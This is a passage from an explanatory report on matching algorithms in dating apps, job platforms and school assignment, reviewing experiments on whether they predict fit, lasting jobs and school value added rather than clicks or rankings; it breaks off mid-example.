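*Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel, 2017) tested whether questionnaires could predict fit, using two speed-dating studies with 350 students in all. The students answered more than 100 sets of questions about their personality, their values and what they wanted in a partner, then went on four-minute dates and rated each person they met.

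The researchers used random forests, a machine-learning method that uses many decision trees and can find complicated combinations of traits. The models explained 4% to 18% of the differences in how keen people were in general and 7% to 27% of the differences in how popular they were, but they could not predict fit at all.

This is strong evidence that a questionnaire can't easily identify two people who will be drawn to each other, but weaker evidence that nobody ever could. The students were similar in age and education, and 350 people is a small sample for a model that has to learn which combinations of traits work. Some of what looks like fit after four minutes is mood or luck, which no model could predict. Dating apps also have more data than a questionnaire provides, including photos, messages and records of millions of past choices.

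Better data may still mostly improve predictions of popularity. A company could test this by comparing its model with a much simpler one that uses only how often each user likes others and how often others like that user. If the full model predicts who will like whom no better than the simple one, it captures nothing about fit.

### Predicting which relationships go well

Attraction after four minutes is also very different from a happy relationship. In *Machine Learning Uncovers the Most Robust Self-Report Predictors of Relationship Quality Across 43 Longitudinal Couples Studies*, Joel and colleagues (2020) combined data on 11,196 couples and again used random forests. The table shows the maximum share of the variation in relationship quality that their models could explain.

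| What the model knew | Quality at the start of the study | Quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| People's views of their relationship, such as how committed they thought their partner was | 45% | 18% |
| People's own traits, such as life satisfaction, depression and anxiety about relationships | 21% | 12% |

The best predictors were people's views of their relationship, which don't exist until a couple has met. An app could ask about the traits in the second row before people meet, but a person who is satisfied with life may be happier with almost any partner, so those traits don't show whom that person should meet. Once the models included people's views of their own relationship, adding either their traits or their partner's answers did not improve the predictions. The models also largely failed to predict whose relationship would get better or worse during the study.

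The study included only existing couples, so it left out people who met and immediately decided they didn't suit each other. A model might be better at ruling out such pairs than at predicting which established couples will last. Even so, the study gives little support to the idea that an algorithm could forecast the next ten years of a relationship from two personality profiles.

### Giving people what they say they want

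Another approach is to ask people to describe their ideal partner and find someone who matches. Eastwick and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how much they wanted each of 35 traits, then rated a partner or someone they were interested in on the same traits.

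People felt more positive about partners who matched their ideals, with a standardised effect of 0.19. This was partly because most people want the same traits, such as kindness, so someone who has them will match almost anyone's ideals. Accounting for that reduced the effect to 0.11. For single traits, the effect averaged 0.04.

A correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in how people feel about their partners, but it can still be useful to an app that chooses from many candidates. The best match out of 100 will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so that person should be a better partner than a random candidate by about 0.11 × 2.5 = 0.28 standard deviations. The top match would be a better partner than a random candidate about 58% of the time. This advantage is modest, but it is three times the satisfaction gap that Kowal and colleagues' regressions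 found between online and offline couples.

An app would probably achieve less. The study relied on people's descriptions of their own partners, and someone in love may overestimate how closely a partner matches their ideal. An app has only the candidate's own profile. The best match must also be willing to meet, and may be the best match for many other people. The calculation is a reason to test preference matching in practice, and to distrust any app that presents a high compatibility score as near certainty.

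### Language models as matchmakers

Language models can use information that a questionnaire would miss, such as how people write about their families or what they find funny. They can also simulate how two people might interact. The system in *Love First, Know Later* (2025) has language models play two people in a series of situations, then uses the results to judge whether the two are compatible. The idea is that people's reactions at important moments reveal more than a comparison of their profiles.

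The paper proves that the system's matches approach an ideal stable matching as the simulated people behave more like the real ones. It doesn't solve the harder problem of making the simulation accurate, which requires predicting how two strangers would treat each other when they may not know that themselves. The paper also tests the method on speed-dating and divorce data. A method could predict who says yes on a speed date by identifying who is popular, so these tests also need to separate popularity from fit.

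A model given two people's messages to each other may predict well whether they should meet, because the conversation has already shown how they get on. That would be useful, but it would not help choose which strangers to introduce before they have exchanged any messages.

A dating app could test any of these methods directly by introducing each user to two people, one predicted to be the best fit and one chosen at random, without revealing which is which. If every user appears exactly once in each set of pairs, both sets have the same mix of popular users and of users who tend to like most people, so any difference in how the pairs get on must come from fit or chance.

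The test would need to be large. If 1% of the random pairs were still together after a year, and choosing pairs for fit raised that to 1.2%, the app would need about 43,000 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The biggest apps have more than enough users for this, but a company that profits when users come back may have little reason to run the test.

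## Job platforms: who pays, what is recommended and how the jobs turn out

Employers usually pay for job sites, so unlike a dating app whose user finds a partner, a job site doesn't lose a subscription when a job seeker finds work. Job outcomes are also easier to study than relationships, because governments keep records of who has a job and what they earn. Researchers have used these records to test job recommendations in large randomised experiments, though usually for only about a year.

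### What employers pay for

Indeed lets employers post up to three free jobs a month, but these slip down the search results as new ones arrive. Sponsored jobs keep a prominent place for as long as the employer pays. Depending on the account and country, the employer pays for each click on the job or for each application started. According to Indeed's *Pay per started application*, eligible employers in Canada move to paying per started application automatically and can't switch back. The employer can be charged as soon as someone presses the "Apply" button.

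ZipRecruiter, an American rival, relies more on employer subscriptions. The company's *Revenue Information* for 2025 attributes $345 million of its $449 million revenue to subscriptions and the rest to performance-based charges.

Under each of these prices, a site earns money for something different. Suppose a site can put one of three vacancies at the top of its list, and showing each one 10,000 times would have the following results.

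| | A: vague advert with a high salary | B: permanent job | C: temporary job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 600 | 500 |
| Started applications | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Hires | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Still in the job after a year | 4 | 9 | 2 |

The site earns the most from ad A if it charges $1 per click, from ad B if it charges $5 per started application, and from ad C if it charges a fixed fee per hire. Ad B also leads to the largest number of lasting jobs, but charging per application favours it only by chance. The job site Indeed sets prices by auction, and if C's employer bid $8 per started application while B's stayed at $5, the site would earn $1,200 from C and only $1,000 from B.

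Charging per application also creates a milder version of the dating app's problem. B's employer pays $100 for the 20 applications it needs to make a hire. If the site sent less suitable people and the employer needed 40, the site would earn $200 from the same vacancy. A service that charges recruiters for each message they send to candidates has a similar incentive, since it earns more when the first few messages fail.

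But employers are harder to fool than single people. A company that fills 50 vacancies a year can calculate its cost per hire on each site and move its budget accordingly, whereas hardly anyone can compare how much they would have to spend on Tinder and on Hinge to find a spouse. ZipRecruiter assumes in its accounts that a customer stays for about four years, so it would be unwise to annoy one for an extra $100.

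That discipline protects the employer more than the worker. Suppose Sam takes a job at $18 an hour when another employer on the site would have paid him $22. If both employers fill their vacancies, neither has a reason to complain, and the site earns the same as it would have if Sam had found the better job, even if it charges a fee per hire.

### What the sites say they aim for

Recruit Holdings, the Japanese company that owns Indeed, describes its goal mostly in terms of speed. On an earnings call for its 2025 financial year, it said Indeed aims to make hiring more efficient for employers and help job seekers find jobs "faster and more easily". On another call, Recruit Holdings (2026) put more weight on employers, arguing that data about job seekers means little by itself in hiring: "What matters is whether the company likes that person or not." It has therefore concentrated its AI development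 on tools for employers for the past two to three years.

Indeed has a good business reason for this. ERE Weekly, a recruitment newsletter, reports that Indeed's revenue is growing while the number of job postings shrinks, which can't continue indefinitely. The company now wants a share of everything employers spend on hiring, including recruiters' salaries and agency fees. It estimates that total at $200 billion to $300 billion, compared with $34 billion for job advertising. To win that money, Indeed has to save employers the work of sorting through unsuitable applicants.

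That work has grown because applying has become easy. Fore (2026), in *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a ‘vicious cycle’*, describes hiring managers sifting through AI-written and fake applications while real applicants hear nothing back. If software can start applications by the thousand, the number of started applications is a worse proxy for hires than it used to be.

In a 2026 press release, Indeed said that it builds products to improve "hiring outcomes, not just clicks or applications". It is connected to more than 350 of the systems that employers use to manage applicants, so it can see what happens after someone applies. Indeed can therefore train its software on hires as well as clicks, at least for employers that use those systems. In the release, Indeed didn't mention how long people stay in the jobs or what they earn.

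Smaller sites describe other goals. Welcome to the Jungle tells job seekers that it shows them jobs where they have a real chance of hearing from the employer, and that employers' advertising budgets don't affect the ranking. ZipRecruiter's *Shareholder Letter* (2025) highlights its number of paying employers, 66,302 in the second quarter of 2025. But ZipRecruiter also owns Breakroom, which has collected over a million workplace ratings from US workers, including information about pay. A site could use such ratings to avoid recommending jobs that people regret taking.

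### What a recommendation is worth to a job seeker

Bied and colleagues, who ran the French experiments described earlier, give a formula for what a recommender should maximise if it works for the job seeker. The value of showing someone a vacancy is

*chance that they apply × chance that the employer then hires them × gain from the job*

The gain is how much better the job would be than continuing to search, after allowing for the cost of applying and the pain of rejection. The next table applies the formula to three invented vacancies and gives the gain in euros per month.

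| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance of a hire after applying | Gain | Value of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 90% | 5% | €1,000 | €45 |
| Good job | 80% | 20% | €600 | €96 |
| Easy job to get | 50% | 50% | €300 | €75 |

A recommender that maximises applications would show the dream job. One that maximises hires would show the easy job, because it leads to a hire 25% of the time, compared with 16% for the good job. Neither would show the good job, although it is worth the most to the job seeker.

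One of the older algorithms that did worse in those experiments used machine learning to predict hires. So replacing an early proxy with a later one, such as hires, doesn't necessarily improve a recommender, because people won't apply for jobs they don't want.

The formula is weak on long-run outcomes because, in the model behind it, every job ends at the same rate. A job that lasts ten years therefore gets no extra weight unless job seekers already value its security when they decide whether to apply.

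### From clicks to jobs in Sweden

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, followed the effects of recommendations much further. They worked with Platsbanken, Sweden's largest job board, run by the public employment service. Their software learned only from clicks, and suggested to each user vacancies that people with similar click histories had viewed. To avoid sending everyone to the same employers, it left out vacancies with more than 200 clicks in the previous month.

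From April 2021 to March 2022, the researchers showed these suggestions to a random half of 1.9 million users. They also randomly chose which of 605,000 vacancies could appear as suggestions. For about 245,000 users registered with the employment service, they could check official records of work and earnings until June 2022, three to fourteen months after each person joined the experiment.

| Outcome | Effect of showing suggestions |
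|---|---|
| Clicks on recommended vacancies | +44% |
| All clicks | +0.4% |
| Applications to recommended vacancies | +31% |
| All applications | No detectable change |
| Share who had any paid work | +0.7% |
| Average earnings | No statistically significant change |

The effect shrinks at almost every step. People clicked on the suggestions instead of other vacancies, so total clicks hardly changed. Out of every 1,000 job seekers, about 609 found some work with the suggestions, compared with 605 without them. That is still worthwhile for software that costs very little per person, but judging it by the 44% would be very misleading.

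The estimated effects on earnings were positive and about the same size as those on employment. Earnings vary much more between people, so even this experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

Recommending a vacancy made a person about 10% more likely to work at that workplace, mostly instead of at another one. The effect was about twice as large for young, unemployed and less educated people. It was also larger for vacancies that few others had viewed and for jobs further from home. A recommender seems to help most when it suggests vacancies that people would have missed, but an algorithm that maximises clicks would tend to suggest already popular ones.

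### Other trials of job advice

*The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search* (Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in France with about 800,000 job seekers and 40,000 establishments. The algorithm directed job seekers towards employers that were likely to hire, and it chose recommendations to maximise total hiring rather than clicks. An application to a recommended firm was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as one to an average firm, but the rate at which people found short-term jobs rose by only 1%.

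The two figures are compatible because people mostly ignored the advice. The researchers found only a modest increase in applications to the recommended firms. An application redirected from an average firm to a recommended one is 170% more likely to succeed, so redirecting six applications in every thousand would raise total successes by 1%. An earlier version of the work, *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, reported a 2% rise in job finding among women, partly because the encouragement made them search harder.

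Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, used better measures of lasting success. They suggested alternative occupations to long-term unemployed people in the UK and built the suggestions into the searches on a job site. Before the trial, they registered "finding a stable job" and reaching a set level of total earnings as their main measures. The effects on both were positive, and statistically significant among people who searched at least once. People who never searched can't have seen the suggestions, so leaving them out is reasonable as long as the offer of advice didn't affect who searched.

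In a large French trial, researchers encouraged job seekers to use Bob Emploi, a website with personalised tips. According to AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, users felt better supported but were no more likely to find work. A satisfaction survey alone would therefore have made the site look successful.

A job site can temporarily reduce employment. In *How do digital platforms affect employment and job search?* (2024), Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder gave a random group of vocational graduates in India access to a job portal. At first, those with access worked less than other graduates, apparently because they expected the portal to bring better offers and held out for them. Waiting can leave people better off if those offers arrive, but otherwise the portal's false hope makes them lose months of wages. Counts of registrations or job alerts would not show this loss.

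### When everyone gets the same advice

A recommender can help one job seeker at another's expense. This is called displacement, and ordinary experiments can easily miss it. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 100 vacancies, and a recommender advises half of the job seekers. If 60 of the advised job seekers and 40 of the others find work, the advice appears to raise job finding by 50%. But if the town would have filled the same 100 vacancies anyway, the advice only changed who got them.

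Researchers can detect this by randomising in two stages. They first randomly choose what share of people in each town will receive advice, then randomly choose the people. Comparing people with and without advice in the same town shows whether advice gives recipients an advantage over their neighbours. Comparing towns shows how everyone's outcomes change as more people receive advice.

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, used this design with all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark on 17 March 2019. In ten municipalities, nobody received advice. In another 44, each job seeker had a 60% chance of receiving it, and in the remaining 44 a 90% chance.

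The advice appeared on a website that everyone on benefits had to visit at least once a week. Some people saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had listed. Others saw suggestions for different occupations, based on moves that unemployed Danes had made, and a third group saw both. The researchers then followed everyone's hours and earnings for a year.

In a simple comparison of people with and without advice, vacancy counts raised earnings by only about 2% over the year, and occupation suggestions had no clear effect. The results changed when the researchers accounted for how many other people in the area had received advice. The table adds up their estimates for people who saw one kind of advice or none. Each figure is the difference, in Danish kroner, between the yearly earnings of these people and those of people without advice in areas where few others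 had it. Average earnings were about 146,000 kroner.

| Share of local job seekers with advice | No advice | Occupation suggestions | Vacancy counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 0 | +12,700 | +12,400 |
| 50–75% | +3,300 | +4,500 | +6,300 |
| Over 75% | +3,000 | +1,000 | +2,300 |

Advice raised people's earnings by 8.5% to 8.7% where few others had it, but the advantage disappeared where most people had it, because those who followed the same advice competed for the same jobs. People without advice didn't lose, and may have gained a little because some of their rivals had gone elsewhere, although those gains could be due to chance.

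Application records support this explanation. In areas where few people received advice, the recipients applied to occupations with less competition. As more people received it, that advantage shrank and then reversed.

The earnings gain of nearly 9% is uncertain. Each municipality gave advice to nobody, to about 60% of job seekers or to about 90%, and the researchers averaged these shares across neighbouring municipalities. Someone who received advice could therefore be in the group with the lowest average share only if they lived near one of the ten municipalities that gave none, so the estimate depends on a few parts of Denmark. Reassuringly, people unemployed in the same places a year earlier had shown no significant differences. But the occupation suggestions raised the share of applications going to suggested occupations by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%, and it is hard to see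 how so small a change could raise earnings by nearly 9%. The finding that the benefit shrinks as more people receive advice is easier to believe than the exact size of the benefit.

The experiment also left out employed people who were looking for a new job. If some of them missed out on jobs that went to better-informed unemployed people, the national gain would be smaller than the table suggests.

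Le Barbanchon and colleagues looked for displacement in Sweden by excluding whole local job markets from the recommendations, and found no clear sign of it. This is possibly because their software suggested particular vacancies, different for each person, and avoided the most popular ones, whereas the Danish website gave the same advice to people with similar profiles. But the Swedish gains were also so small that displacement could have cancelled a good part of them without being detected.

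Job sites can have a problem similar to CoupLink's with overloaded women. A new ranking may look excellent when a site tests it on 5% of users but help them much less once everyone has it. A site can check for this by randomising whole cities as well as individuals.

### A quick job and a lasting one

The experiments differ in how much they reveal about the jobs people found.

| Experiment | Main outcomes | What it shows about the quality of the job |
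|---|---|---|
| Bied and colleagues, France | Clicks and applications | Only what people's choices imply |
| Le Barbanchon and colleagues, Sweden | Clicks, applications, work and earnings | No clear change in earnings |
| Behaghel and colleagues, France | Applications and hiring | The extra jobs were short-term |
| Belot and colleagues, UK | Stable work and total earnings | Improvement among people who searched |
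| Kelley and colleagues, India | Work and expectations | People held out for better offers |
| Altmann and colleagues, Denmark | Applications, hours and earnings | Higher earnings over a year, if few others had advice |

Whether a job is short-term can matter a great deal. In *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, Autor and Houseman (2010) studied Work First, a programme in Detroit that required people on welfare to look for work. They found that about 20% of the jobs participants got were with temporary-help agencies, which hire people quickly and send them to other companies, often for only a few weeks. Supporters hoped these jobs would lead to permanent ones.

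People who find permanent jobs may have more experience or fewer problems at home than people who find temporary ones, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Detroit's system allowed a better comparison because the city sent new clients in rotation to several non-profit contractors it paid to find people work. Which contractor a client got was therefore close to random, and some contractors placed far more people in temporary jobs than others did.

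Suppose two contractors each place 30 of every 100 clients in permanent jobs, but the first also places 30 in temporary jobs and the second only 20. If every 100 of the first contractor's clients go on to earn $5,000 less in total than the second's, the ten extra temporary placements reduced earnings by an average of $500 each. This assumes the contractors don't differ in other ways that affect earnings, such as how well they train people for interviews.

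Autor and Houseman found that temporary placements did not improve people's later earnings and employment, and may have lowered them. Placements directly with an employer substantially raised both over the seven quarters studied. Their 2005 working paper had reported that temporary jobs raised earnings in the short term, but that lower earnings and less frequent work over the next one to two years cancelled the gain.

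A contractor who looked only at the first few weeks would have counted both kinds of placement as successes. A job site that maximises hires also ignores what happens later, and may well favour temp agencies because they hire so quickly. Someone who can't pay next month's rent may reasonably prefer a temporary job now to a better job later, but the site's operators should at least know which kind of job the site is recommending.

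### How long a first job matters

Seven quarters is a short part of a career. The best-known evidence about longer effects comes from people who finish their education during a recession. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz followed Canadian graduates for ten years. Those who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than those who graduated in normal times. The gap halved within five years and disappeared after about ten.

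If the gap closes steadily and pay would otherwise have stayed the same, the total loss is about 45% of one year's pay. People who graduated in recessions started at lower-paying employers, and many recovered by moving to better ones. The most able graduates moved up fastest, while the losses of the least able lasted much longer.

A recession harms graduates far more than a poor recommendation does, because it reduces the number of good jobs, whereas a recommender mostly affects who gets them. A better ranking is therefore unlikely to add 9% to graduates' pay. Arellano-Bover's *Career Consequences of Firm Heterogeneity for Young Workers* (2024) comes closer to measuring the effect of a single match. He used Spanish records to compare young people who entered the job market when large local firms happened to be hiring with those who entered when those firms weren't. Starting at a larger firm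 raised people's earnings long afterwards, probably because they learned more there.

These studies suggest that the first match deserves more care than later ones, particularly for people who will find it hard to change jobs. A ranking that counts every hire equally gives a 22-year-old's first job the same weight as the eighth job of a 50-year-old who changes employers every few years.

Early pay can also understate how well a job will turn out. A graduate who accepts a lower salary for good training may look worse off after six months but better off after six years. An algorithm that maximises starting pay would steer people away from such jobs, even though starting pay is a better measure than clicks.

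### Following people after AI interviews

AI also affects hiring after people apply. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned them to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

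Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers than those interviewed by humans, and were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job 30 days later. The last figure counts all applicants, including those who never started, so it doesn't show that the AI found people who stayed longer. If human interviews led to 100 starts and 80 of those people were still there after 30 days, AI interviews would lead to 118 starts and about 94 people still there, so about 80% of those who started would remain in both cases.

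The AI interviews led to more hires, and the people hired stayed about as long as before. This is good for the employer, because filling more posts often means accepting people who leave sooner. For the applicants, it matters whether the extra hires would otherwise have been unemployed or in better jobs elsewhere, and an employer's own records can't show that. Thirty days is also a very short time over which to measure whether people stay. The company that employs these workers could easily use its payroll records to extend the comparison to a year.

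## School matching: no retention motive, but still a gap

A public school district gains nothing when a family keeps searching, and it wants every child settled before term starts. But its assignment algorithm still optimizes for how high each child's school ranks on the family's list, which the district can measure within months. That serves children in the long run only if families put the schools that will help their children most near the top.

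### What a school adds

A school's good results don't necessarily mean that it teaches well, because some schools admit pupils who would do well anywhere. Economists therefore try to measure value added, the difference that attending a school makes to its pupils' results.

| School | Pupils with strong scores on arrival | Pupils with weak scores on arrival | Overall graduation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
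| Oak | 90, of whom 81 graduate (90%) | 10, of whom 5 graduate (50%) | 86% |
| Elm | 20, of whom 19 graduate (95%) | 80, of whom 48 graduate (60%) | 67% |

Oak's overall graduation rate is 19 points higher than Elm's, but Elm's rate is 5 points higher among strong pupils and 10 points higher among weak pupils. A parent who went by the overall rate would pick the wrong school for either kind of child.

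The comparison is fair only if pupils who arrive with similar scores are also alike in other ways. If Elm's pupils have more determined parents, some of the value added comes from the parents. To separate the school's effect from the parents', researchers need cases in which chance decided who got in.

### Lotteries and cut-offs

Assignment systems create such cases every year. When a school has too many applicants with the same priority, many districts choose among them by lottery. Winners and losers are then alike on average, so later differences between them come from winning. Researchers adjust for winners who go elsewhere and losers who get in anyway. If 70% of winners and 20% of losers attend the school, winning raises attendance by 50 percentage points. If winners are also 5 points more likely to finish college, attending raises the chance of finishing by 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 points.

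Where schools admit by exam score, researchers can compare pupils just above the cut-off with pupils just below it, who are almost identical except that only the first group got in. *Going to a Better School* (Pop-Eleches and Urquiola, 2011) used almost 2,000 such cut-offs in Romania. Cut-offs show a school's effect only on pupils who barely got in, and admission lotteries show it only for pupils who applied to a popular school.

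Researchers have followed pupils who entered school lotteries in Charlotte, North Carolina, into adulthood. In 2002 the district ended three decades of busing for racial integration and asked parents to rank up to three schools. Every child had a guaranteed place at a neighbourhood school, and lotteries allocated the spare seats at popular ones. *School Choice, School Quality, and Postsecondary Attainment* (Deming, Hastings and colleagues, 2014) linked the high-school lotteries to a national database of college records. Of the 20,021 students in the data, only 1,865 had applied to schools where a lottery decided admission. These students were poorer than the rest and had lower test scores.

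Girls who attended their first-choice school were 14 percentage points more likely to complete a four-year degree, but boys showed no significant gain. The girls earned higher grades and took more college-level courses, while the boys fell in class rank.

The gains also depended on the neighbourhood school, and were largest when it was much worse than the chosen school at sending similar students to college. Deming and colleagues found no benefit from getting a first choice in itself. New York's headline figure is the share of children who get their top choice, so it doesn't distinguish a first choice that greatly affects a child's future from one that makes no difference.

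In *Better Schools, Less Crime?*, Deming (2011) linked Charlotte's middle- and high-school lotteries to arrest and prison records. Over the next seven years, lottery winners at high risk of arrest committed about 50% less crime than similar lottery losers. The effect was concentrated among African American boys, and most of the reduction came after they had left the school. Winning had no detectable effect on test scores, so a district that checked only scores would have missed the benefit.

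A later study, *Does School Choice Leave Behind Future Criminals?* (Bibler, Billings and Ross, 2023), complicates this result. It looks at boys who had not entered the lottery and stayed at their neighbourhood middle school, and compares neighbourhoods where the same share of children could expect to win but, by chance, different shares did. When an average share of the boys in a year group won (about 4%), those left behind had about 8% more arrests between the ages of 16 and 22 than if nobody had won. The winners tended to be stronger students, and losing their influence seems to have harmed their old classmates.

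Across some 10,000 children, Bibler and colleagues estimate that winners had at least 72 fewer arrests and the boys left behind at least 100 more, so total arrests rose by about 0.6%. This net increase is small and can't account for where families would have moved if the district had offered no choice. Still, studies that follow only the winners would miss the additional arrests among the boys left behind. Job advice causes displacement because vacancies are scarce, whereas here good classmates were scarce.

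### Effects that test scores miss

Schools can change pupils' lives in ways that test scores don't measure. *School Effects on Socioemotional Development, School-Based Arrests, and Educational Attainment* (Jackson, Porter and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much each Chicago high school improved students' survey reports of their social well-being and how hard they worked. Among schools with the same effect on test scores, those that improved ninth graders' reports more had fewer arrests at school, and more of their students finished high school and went to college. Adding the survey measure to test scores more than doubled the explained variation in schools' effects on most later outcomes.

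The surveys are a promising early measure because they are cheap and schools can run them in a student's first year. But they might not stay reliable if a school's funding or reputation depended on them, because teachers would find it much easier to coach students to describe themselves as hard-working than to make them hard-working.

*What is a Good School, and Can Parents Tell?* (Beuermann, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) found that a school's effect on high-stakes exams in Trinidad and Tobago was only weakly related to its effects on arrests, dropping out, teenage motherhood and formal employment.

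Evidence from New York is more favourable to test scores. Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?*, found that high schools that raised maths scores also tended to raise graduation and college attendance. One likely reason for the difference is that the New York study measured only academic outcomes. Test scores may predict college attendance fairly well but imprisonment poorly.

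### Do families rank effective schools highly?

The New York study was mainly about what parents choose. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues analysed the ranked lists of more than 250,000 applicants between 2003 and 2007. They split each school's average results into peer quality, which is the part due to the pupils it enrols, and value added.

More effective schools were more popular. A school one standard deviation above average in value added was 0.24 standard deviations more popular. But effective schools also tended to have high-achieving pupils, and when the researchers compared schools with similar pupils, the link between effectiveness and popularity almost disappeared. In the earlier example, parents would choose Oak for its intake and give Elm no credit for its teaching. The result was the same for rich and poor families, for every racial group studied, for children with high and low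 scores, and when the researchers measured effectiveness by college attendance instead of maths scores.

The loss to an individual child could be large. The average first-choice school raised maths scores by 0.07 standard deviations compared with the average school. If parents had ranked schools by effectiveness, the figure would have been 0.43, and their children would have gained another 0.20 from schools that suited them better. The total gain over their actual first choices, 0.56 standard deviations, is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the city's distribution to about the 71st percentile.

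The researchers checked their value-added estimates against real lotteries, and the two agreed reasonably well. But the check was weak because the lotteries mostly moved pupils between similar schools. The researchers also had no lottery data for the college results.

Parents who chose schools by their peers were not necessarily careless. The city's school reports did not include any measure of progress at the time, and peer quality was a sensible guide to value added because the two had a correlation of 0.59. Peers may also matter in themselves. *Social Interactions in Endogenous Groups* (2023) estimates that peers and school effectiveness contribute about equally to short-run outcomes, but that peers contribute more in the long run. This is only a partial defence of New York's parents, because the value-added estimates there measure the whole effect of attending a school. They should already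 include any effect of good classmates on scores or college attendance. Parents who favoured good peers beyond what value added justified must have wanted something else, such as safety or better friends, or been mistaken.

Such choices affect what schools do. If better teaching doesn't attract applicants, a school may select better pupils instead. In New York, the share of programmes that screened applicants by grades, test scores or attendance rose from 36.8% to 40.3% in two years. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues treat this as suggestive evidence that schools were responding to parents. Each school had a reason to compete on the quality of its intake, a proxy for the quality of its teaching, even though the district had no profit motive.

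Parents in Trinidad and Tobago seem to have done better. According to Che and colleagues, a study there found that parents preferred schools that raised scores, and also schools that reduced crime and teenage births and improved employment. Families of low-achieving children cared more about the non-academic effects. An official who looked only at exam results might have mistaken some of these families' good choices for bad ones.

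Rankings can also change quickly. Che and colleagues describe research by Narita on New York families who applied again after receiving their first assignment. More than 70% of them reversed part of their original ranking, mostly because they had learned more about the schools. These families were dissatisfied, so the rate among all families is surely lower. For those who did change their minds, the algorithm had correctly applied rankings that they no longer held by the autumn.

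Researchers can measure what families give up more exactly in Romania, because they know every programme a pupil could have entered. The government assigns pupils in order of their grades and entrance-exam scores, giving each one their highest choice that still has room. Ainsworth, Dehejia and colleagues (2022), in *Why do households leave school value added "on the table"?*, found that the average pupil could have entered a programme with about one standard deviation more value added than the one they attended. That would have raised their chance of passing the final school exam, which universities require, by 12 percentage points. Families came much closer to choosing the most selective programme available, with a gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

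### Helping families choose

If families don't know which schools are effective, a district can tell them. Ainsworth and colleagues asked Romanian parents to rate local programmes, and the ratings explained only 17% of the differences in value added. They then visited randomly chosen middle schools and gave parents a list of the town's programmes ranked by value added.

On average, the children of these parents entered programmes with only 0.05 standard deviations more value added. Parents didn't change their minds about their two favourites, so the list made a difference only further down. Low-achieving pupils who missed both of their top choices gained 0.2 standard deviations, which should raise their chance of passing the final exam by about 2.5 percentage points. (The researchers calculated this from the programmes' past results and did not wait for the exams.)

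They also estimated that at most a quarter of the gap would close if every parent had accurate information. The rest of the gap came mostly from parents' preferences for certain peers and subjects.

Information about admission chances can help as well. Chile assigns school places by deferred acceptance, so families have no reason to hide their true order of preference, but they can only rank schools they know about. In a survey of about 50,000 applicants, only 17% said they knew a lot about a randomly chosen school within two kilometres of their home. Many stopped looking because they wrongly believed they were already sure of a place. Applicants at risk of getting no place overestimated their chances by about 30 percentage points.

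Since 2018 the application website has warned families whose list leaves them with a predicted risk of 30% or more of getting no place. *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) compares applicants just above and just below that threshold. About 22% of those who got the warning added at least one school. Their risk of getting no place fell by 58%, and they enrolled at schools whose value added was 0.10 standard deviations higher.

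The 58% reduction applies only to families who acted on the warning. Suppose 1,000 families each have a 30% risk of getting no place, so that 300 would go without one. If 220 of them add schools and cut their risk to about 13%, that total falls to about 262. This is a good result for a pop-up message, but the other 780 families still face a 30% risk.

The gains also seem to have done little harm to other families. Microeconomic Insights' *Research lessons for practical school choice policy*, written by the researchers, explains that most of the extra placements were in schools with empty seats. A similar system in New Haven, Connecticut, had similar results in a smaller sample. One of the researchers founded the non-profit organisation that runs the warnings, though none of them took payment from it for the study.

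In 2012 Los Angeles grouped some of its neighbourhood high schools into zones and let families rank the schools in their zone, while children elsewhere in the district continued to go to the school for their address. In *The Impact of Public School Choice*, Campos and Kearns compared how results changed in the two parts of the district. By the sixth year, English scores in the zones had risen by 0.16 standard deviations relative to those of comparable students elsewhere, and enrolment in four-year colleges had risen by about 5 percentage points.

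Most of the improvement in scores came from schools getting better rather than from better matching, and the weakest schools improved the most. Unlike New York's parents, families in the zones gave more weight to a school's effectiveness than to peers. Campos and Kearns suggest that this was because the schools in a zone had very similar pupils, so parents had little to gain by choosing a school for its pupils. Parents also had only a few schools to compare and could attend information sessions about them.

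This result is encouraging, but it doesn't come from a lottery, so it depends on the assumption that the zones would otherwise have followed the same path as the rest of the district. Suspensions also rose, so stricter discipline may explain part of the gain. In Chicago Booth's *Does Restricting Choice Lead to Better Schools?*, Campos said the effects might be weaker in a city like New York, or in zones that mixed races or incomes, because families might again choose schools for reasons other than quality.

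Better information can also leave some students worse off when every family uses it. New York began giving its high schools letter grades in 2007. Che and colleagues report Corradini's finding that Black and Hispanic students got into better schools afterwards, largely because white and Asian families paid less attention to the grades. When she simulated a city where every family chose by academic quality and travel time, competition for the best schools increased and Black and Hispanic students received worse offers.

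### What a better forecast would override

A district could go further and assign children to the schools where a model predicts they will do best. Suppose two children compete for one place at Ash and one at Birch.

| Pupil | First choice | Chance of finishing college from Ash | Chance of finishing college from Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | Ash | 50% | 54% |
| Theo | Birch | 42% | 30% |

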